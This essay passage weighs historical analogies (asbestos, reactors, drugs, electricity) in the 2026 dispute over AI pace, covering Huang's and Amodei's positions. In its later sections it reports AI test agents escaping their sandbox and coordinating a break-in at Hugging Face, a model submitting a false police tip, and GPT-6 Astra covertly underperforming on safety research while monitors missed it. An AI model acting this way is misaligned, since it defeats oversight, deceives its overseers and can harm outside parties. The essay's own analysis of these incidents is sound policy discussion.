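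### What people do with the extra time

Delay can also help by giving people time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below about 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. In the paper's example, safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to that research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or up to 30 with the permitted delay.

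The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. Even that may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power for development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan takes the other main figures from forecasters' judgements, so the result shows how these quantities are related but does not estimate the actual danger.

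Two other papers consider adoption that is merely too fast for people or firms to absorb. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy with a limited capacity to adjust, and finds that some finite speed of adoption beats instant adoption unless the gains from the technology are large enough. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single firm choosing whether to deploy AI, wait or run a pilot, and finds no general rule in favour of going faster or waiting longer. A pilot is worthwhile if what the firm learns will still be useful after a better model replaces the one it tested. Waiting is better if little of what it learns would carry over and a full system would be hard to change later.

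In Gan's model, a month of delay is useful only for the research done in that month. The halt in sales of leaded petrol in 1925 allowed time for one seven-month study, which was too short to reveal a slow harm.

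## How these histories are used in the dispute over AI

People who argue over the pace of artificial intelligence cite asbestos, reactors, medicines and electricity, and seldom formal models such as Gan's. They tend to pick the history that supports the speed they already favour. The argument grew sharper in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into a real company's computers during a test. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argues for speed, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down.

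### Asbestos

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared machine learning with asbestos in 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?*, he said machine learning turns up everywhere even though nobody explicitly installed it, and that it may have "latent bad effects that you might regret later", when it is too hard to remove. A hospital, for example, can acquire machine learning inside a scanner or a scheduling program without deciding to buy it.

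The comparison with asbestos fits the difficulty of removing a technology better than it fits delayed harm. Nobody has shown that machine learning has a delayed harm like mesothelioma. But chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so the harms doctors and engineers have seen so far are bound to be ones that appear quickly, as the first X-ray cancers did. AI should also be easier to remove than asbestos. A hospital that knows which of its products contain a model can replace them without spreading anything harmful, so a simple register of those products would deal with much of Zittrain's worry.

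The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos we're shoveling into the walls of our high-tech society" in *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, published on Pluralistic in January 2026. He argues that code needs constant repair because the systems around it keep changing. For example, some programs gave the centre of the United States as a phone's position when they could not locate it, which sent angry strangers to a house in Kansas. AI writes code much faster than people can check it, so Doctorow expects later generations to spend their careers removing it. He makes an exception for one-off programs that nothing else depends on, and for programmers who choose when to use AI.

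Doctorow's argument rests on the claim that AI can write code but cannot maintain it, which has quickly become outdated. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Models that can repair old code make the clean-up cheaper, whereas no tool has made asbestos cheaper to clean up. Doctorow's argument is stronger for code that nobody reviews.

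### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and propose treaties or an international inspectorate like the one that tracks uranium. The usual objection to the comparison is that uranium is scarce and hard to process, while anyone can copy a finished AI model as a file. The review accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but finds it useful as a source of ideas and warnings about arrangements that failed.

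Nuclear *power* is more informative about pace. American utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run, and AI developers also train each generation of models before they have much experience with the last. The developers do get more experience than the utilities did, because millions of people use a model within weeks of its release. Nuclear operators also set a useful precedent after Three Mile Island, when they began sharing reports of faults because one company's accident could close every plant.

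Critics of fast AI deployment also draw on the public reaction to nuclear accidents. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that an AI disaster could set off a furious backlash and excessive regulation. Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima are a fair precedent for such a backlash. The United States is a weaker one, since its nuclear boom had ended before any famous accident.

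### Medicines and aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator. Developers would have to put their most capable models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release.

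Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why he did not ask for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now thinks the dangers are definite enough for binding rules, chiefly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026. Gathering evidence first is a sensible response to the dilemma, but it works only if lawmakers can act on the evidence in time, and Amodei says Congress can take several years.

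In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's review deadlines, and Carson Ezell found that the drug comparison fits AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed chemical, but a developer can alter a model after approval and other firms can build on it. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to design a trial around them, and a model can hurt people who never used it.

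The arithmetic of testing is also different for AI. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials exclude only harms more common than 1 in 1,000. If a model handles a billion requests a day and fails dangerously once in ten million, it fails dangerously 100 times a day. But software tests are inexpensive, and a developer who runs three million without a failure can exclude failures more common than one in a million, as long as the tests resemble real use. Attackers make that resemblance hard to achieve because they search for the rare requests that cause failures.

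A rule that applies only when a product is sold would also not have covered the 2026 break-in, which happened during a developer's own test. Before 1962, drug law had the same gap, and Merrell gave thalidomide to thousands of Americans as research.

### Electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to notice harms and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor making society more resilient rather than restricting the technology.

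They restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

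More than a billion people use AI about four years after chatbots became popular, while only about half of American homes had electricity in 1925, more than forty years after Edison opened a power station in New York. This faster spread does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because typing questions into a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. The electricity comparison is more seriously limited by covering only harms that come through adoption, such as lost jobs or bad medical software. A break-in by AI agents can happen before any customer has changed how they work.

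### Huang's case for speed

Huang also compares AI with electricity, but he does so to argue for deploying it quickly. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* reports his speech to ministers in September 2026. He said AI is infrastructure, like water and roads, and that the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind. He asked governments to regulate real problems and leave "theoretical harms" alone. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced.

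In an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, reported in Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), Huang said the break-in had exposed two engineering problems. Testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had told the software which ways of reaching its goal were off limits. He said a company that cannot control a product should not sell it, and if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". By his account, Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on checking its designs, while most AI laboratories spend 80% on making models more capable. He expects them to reverse that ratio, and he supports outside safety auditors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) also reports his view that governments already have plenty of laws and should apply them.

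Huang also argues that alarm does harm. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports his concern that talk of doom will put young people off going to college. He dismissed an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of causing society to collapse, and pointed to Hinton's mistaken advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton has called such estimates a "wild guess".

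The MMR vaccine scare supports Huang's point about alarm. But a rough probability can still be useful if people treat it as rough. The officials behind the 1976 swine flu campaign never stated one, so they had no estimate to revise when the virus failed to spread.

The car is an awkward example for Huang, because Collingridge used it as an example of a technology that people understood too late. Crashes were visible at once and engineers learned from them, but lead from exhausts harmed children for half a century before the United States limited it. A rule against regulating theoretical harms would also have prevented the American ban on CFC spray cans.

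His standard for companies is still stricter than the Kehoe rule, because he would stop a product that its maker cannot control even before there is proof of injury. The standard depends on the maker noticing the problem and admitting it, which he expects legal liability to motivate. Liability came too late to influence asbestos managers, whose successors paid the claims, but it should work better for harms that appear within days.

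Nvidia earns more when developers build faster. Hong points out that a turn towards security would also sell chips, and Nvidia has launched its own system for keeping agents under control. Huang, in turn, says in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that the cybersecurity industry is talking up the danger because it has products to launch.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand the systems. The second is the break-in. He fears, in his own judgement, that within 6 to 12 months agents with the same faults and more ability could take over much of the internet.

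He also says he opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or attack computers, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show these problems, and he thinks one or two extra years spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, too, a delay helps only if researchers can use it to learn about the dangers.

His plan has three steps:

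1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for an American law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

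Under his speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This is close to the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. It requires a regulator who can see what a company does inside its laboratory.

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused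 general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued the rest of its research.

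| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The model's ranges are very wide, so the ranking of the measures is more informative than the exact medians. The ranking makes sense, because a waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next, while a late training run leaves that feedback mostly intact. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right even if the technology arrives almost on schedule, because a company can lose a good part of its lead in that time.

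Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the size of the task. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so the group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems but doubts that careful operation will be enough for much stronger ones.

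### Who checks the companies

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to letting developers design their own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that banks admit government supervisors because the law compels them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He predicts that evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

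The sellers of leaded petrol paid for the research on it, which supports Karpf's suspicion. Amodei concedes part of the problem, saying of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

So far the evaluators have not behaved as if the companies controlled them. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Ethyl's contract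 with the Bureau of Mines would have let Ethyl object to such criticism before publication. But METR has no power to stop a training run or a release, so Karpf's case for government authority stands.

Money also complicates the dispute. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its November essay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company made an earlier call for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed for that listing. TechSpot reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow down, which the plaintiffs see as a way to limit competition. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had few commercial interests to protect and no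 such legal risk. Dina reports that more than 1,300 laboratory employees have signed a letter stating that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Huang rejects this, arguing that nobody forces a company to sell an untested product.

### The break-in as an early warning

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had coordinated the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

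Huang and Amodei disagree about what the event means. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account of the Klein interview, Huang regards AI as software with an objective but no will of its own, so he thinks better isolation and clearer limits would solve the problem. Amodei thinks the same faults in a more capable group of agents could have been catastrophic.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse is the closest match among the historical cases. It did no harm because the reactor was at low power, but the same fault led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was near full power. Engineers could have read the first event as proof that operators recover in time or as a preview of what would happen at higher power, and the second reading was right. The case shows that a harmless first incident is little evidence that later ones will be harmless if its small scale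 was what prevented harm. It does not prove Amodei right about AI, because most small faults never become large ones.

The break-in counts as an early warning. How far it generalises is uncertain, because the test had asked the agents to attack computers, and an agent that answers customers' emails may behave differently. But Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and Hong mentions others at Google, so one company's carelessness cannot explain them all.

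No one needs to wait for Huang and Amodei to settle their disagreement before acting on the warning, because both want agents properly contained and outsiders checking the work. Telling every developer exactly how the containment failed would take very little effort, as passing on the warning in Dunn's memo would have at Babcock & Wilcox.

### Growth, detection and recall

METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a regulator took ten months to review a model, as the FDA usually does with a drug, the newest models could handle tasks about seven times as long by the time it decided. Its decision would still be correct for the model it covered, but few people would want that model by then. AI rules therefore need either much faster reviews or limits on how quickly developers move to the next model.

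Late harm from asbestos grew with exposure. Doubling an AI model's ability is different, because a more capable model can do more damage even if the number of users stays the same.

Companies have been slow to discover some AI incidents. In July 2026, during a test, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Two months is far shorter than the latency of mesothelioma, and the tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But at METR's rate, the length of task that AI can complete grows by nearly half in that time.

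Software has an advantage over asbestos because it leaves records. A developer can log every action an agent takes and search the logs years later, whereas no one measured the dust in Murray's carding room. The logs help only if somebody reads them and the monitoring works. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Asbestos and the other historical hazards could not behave in ways that hid the harm.

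Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. If customers reach it over the internet, the company can patch it for everyone overnight or switch it off, which is faster than a drug recall. Customers who have built their business on the model may object, but that lock-in is commercial, not physical.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. In 1937 the FDA recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir by following the shipments, but no agency could do the same with a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so protecting them better is a good use of Anthropic's delay. Publishing weights also helps independent researchers, who can study them without the developer's permission, much as Patterson could measure lead in the Greenland ice.

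When a model runs on a company's own computers, releasing it quickly and monitoring it closely resembles Britain's handling of the AstraZeneca vaccine, where officials could change course within weeks. Publishing a model's weights is more like releasing CFC gas, which nobody can collect once it has escaped. A single rule for releasing AI would be too strict for models on company computers or too lax for published weights.

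### The cost of waiting

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI kills people, as the slow approval of beta-blockers did.

Suppose AI eventually prevents a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, or about 16,000 a day. If Anthropic's six-week pause delayed that whole benefit by six weeks, about 690,000 more people would die. If it delayed the benefit by 2.5 days, as the AI Futures Project's estimate for dangerous capabilities might suggest, about 41,000 more would die. The six-week delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by at least about 0.7 percentage points, and the 2.5-day delay if it lowered that chance by at least about 0.04 points.

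Critics complain that the delay gains only days, but the time lost is just as short. The real loss is probably smaller than either figure, because doctors and scientists can keep using the models already on sale, and new medicines must still go through trials that take years. By contrast, a broad pause of several years could, on these assumptions, lead to millions of deaths, and would be justified only if researchers used the time to reduce the danger substantially.
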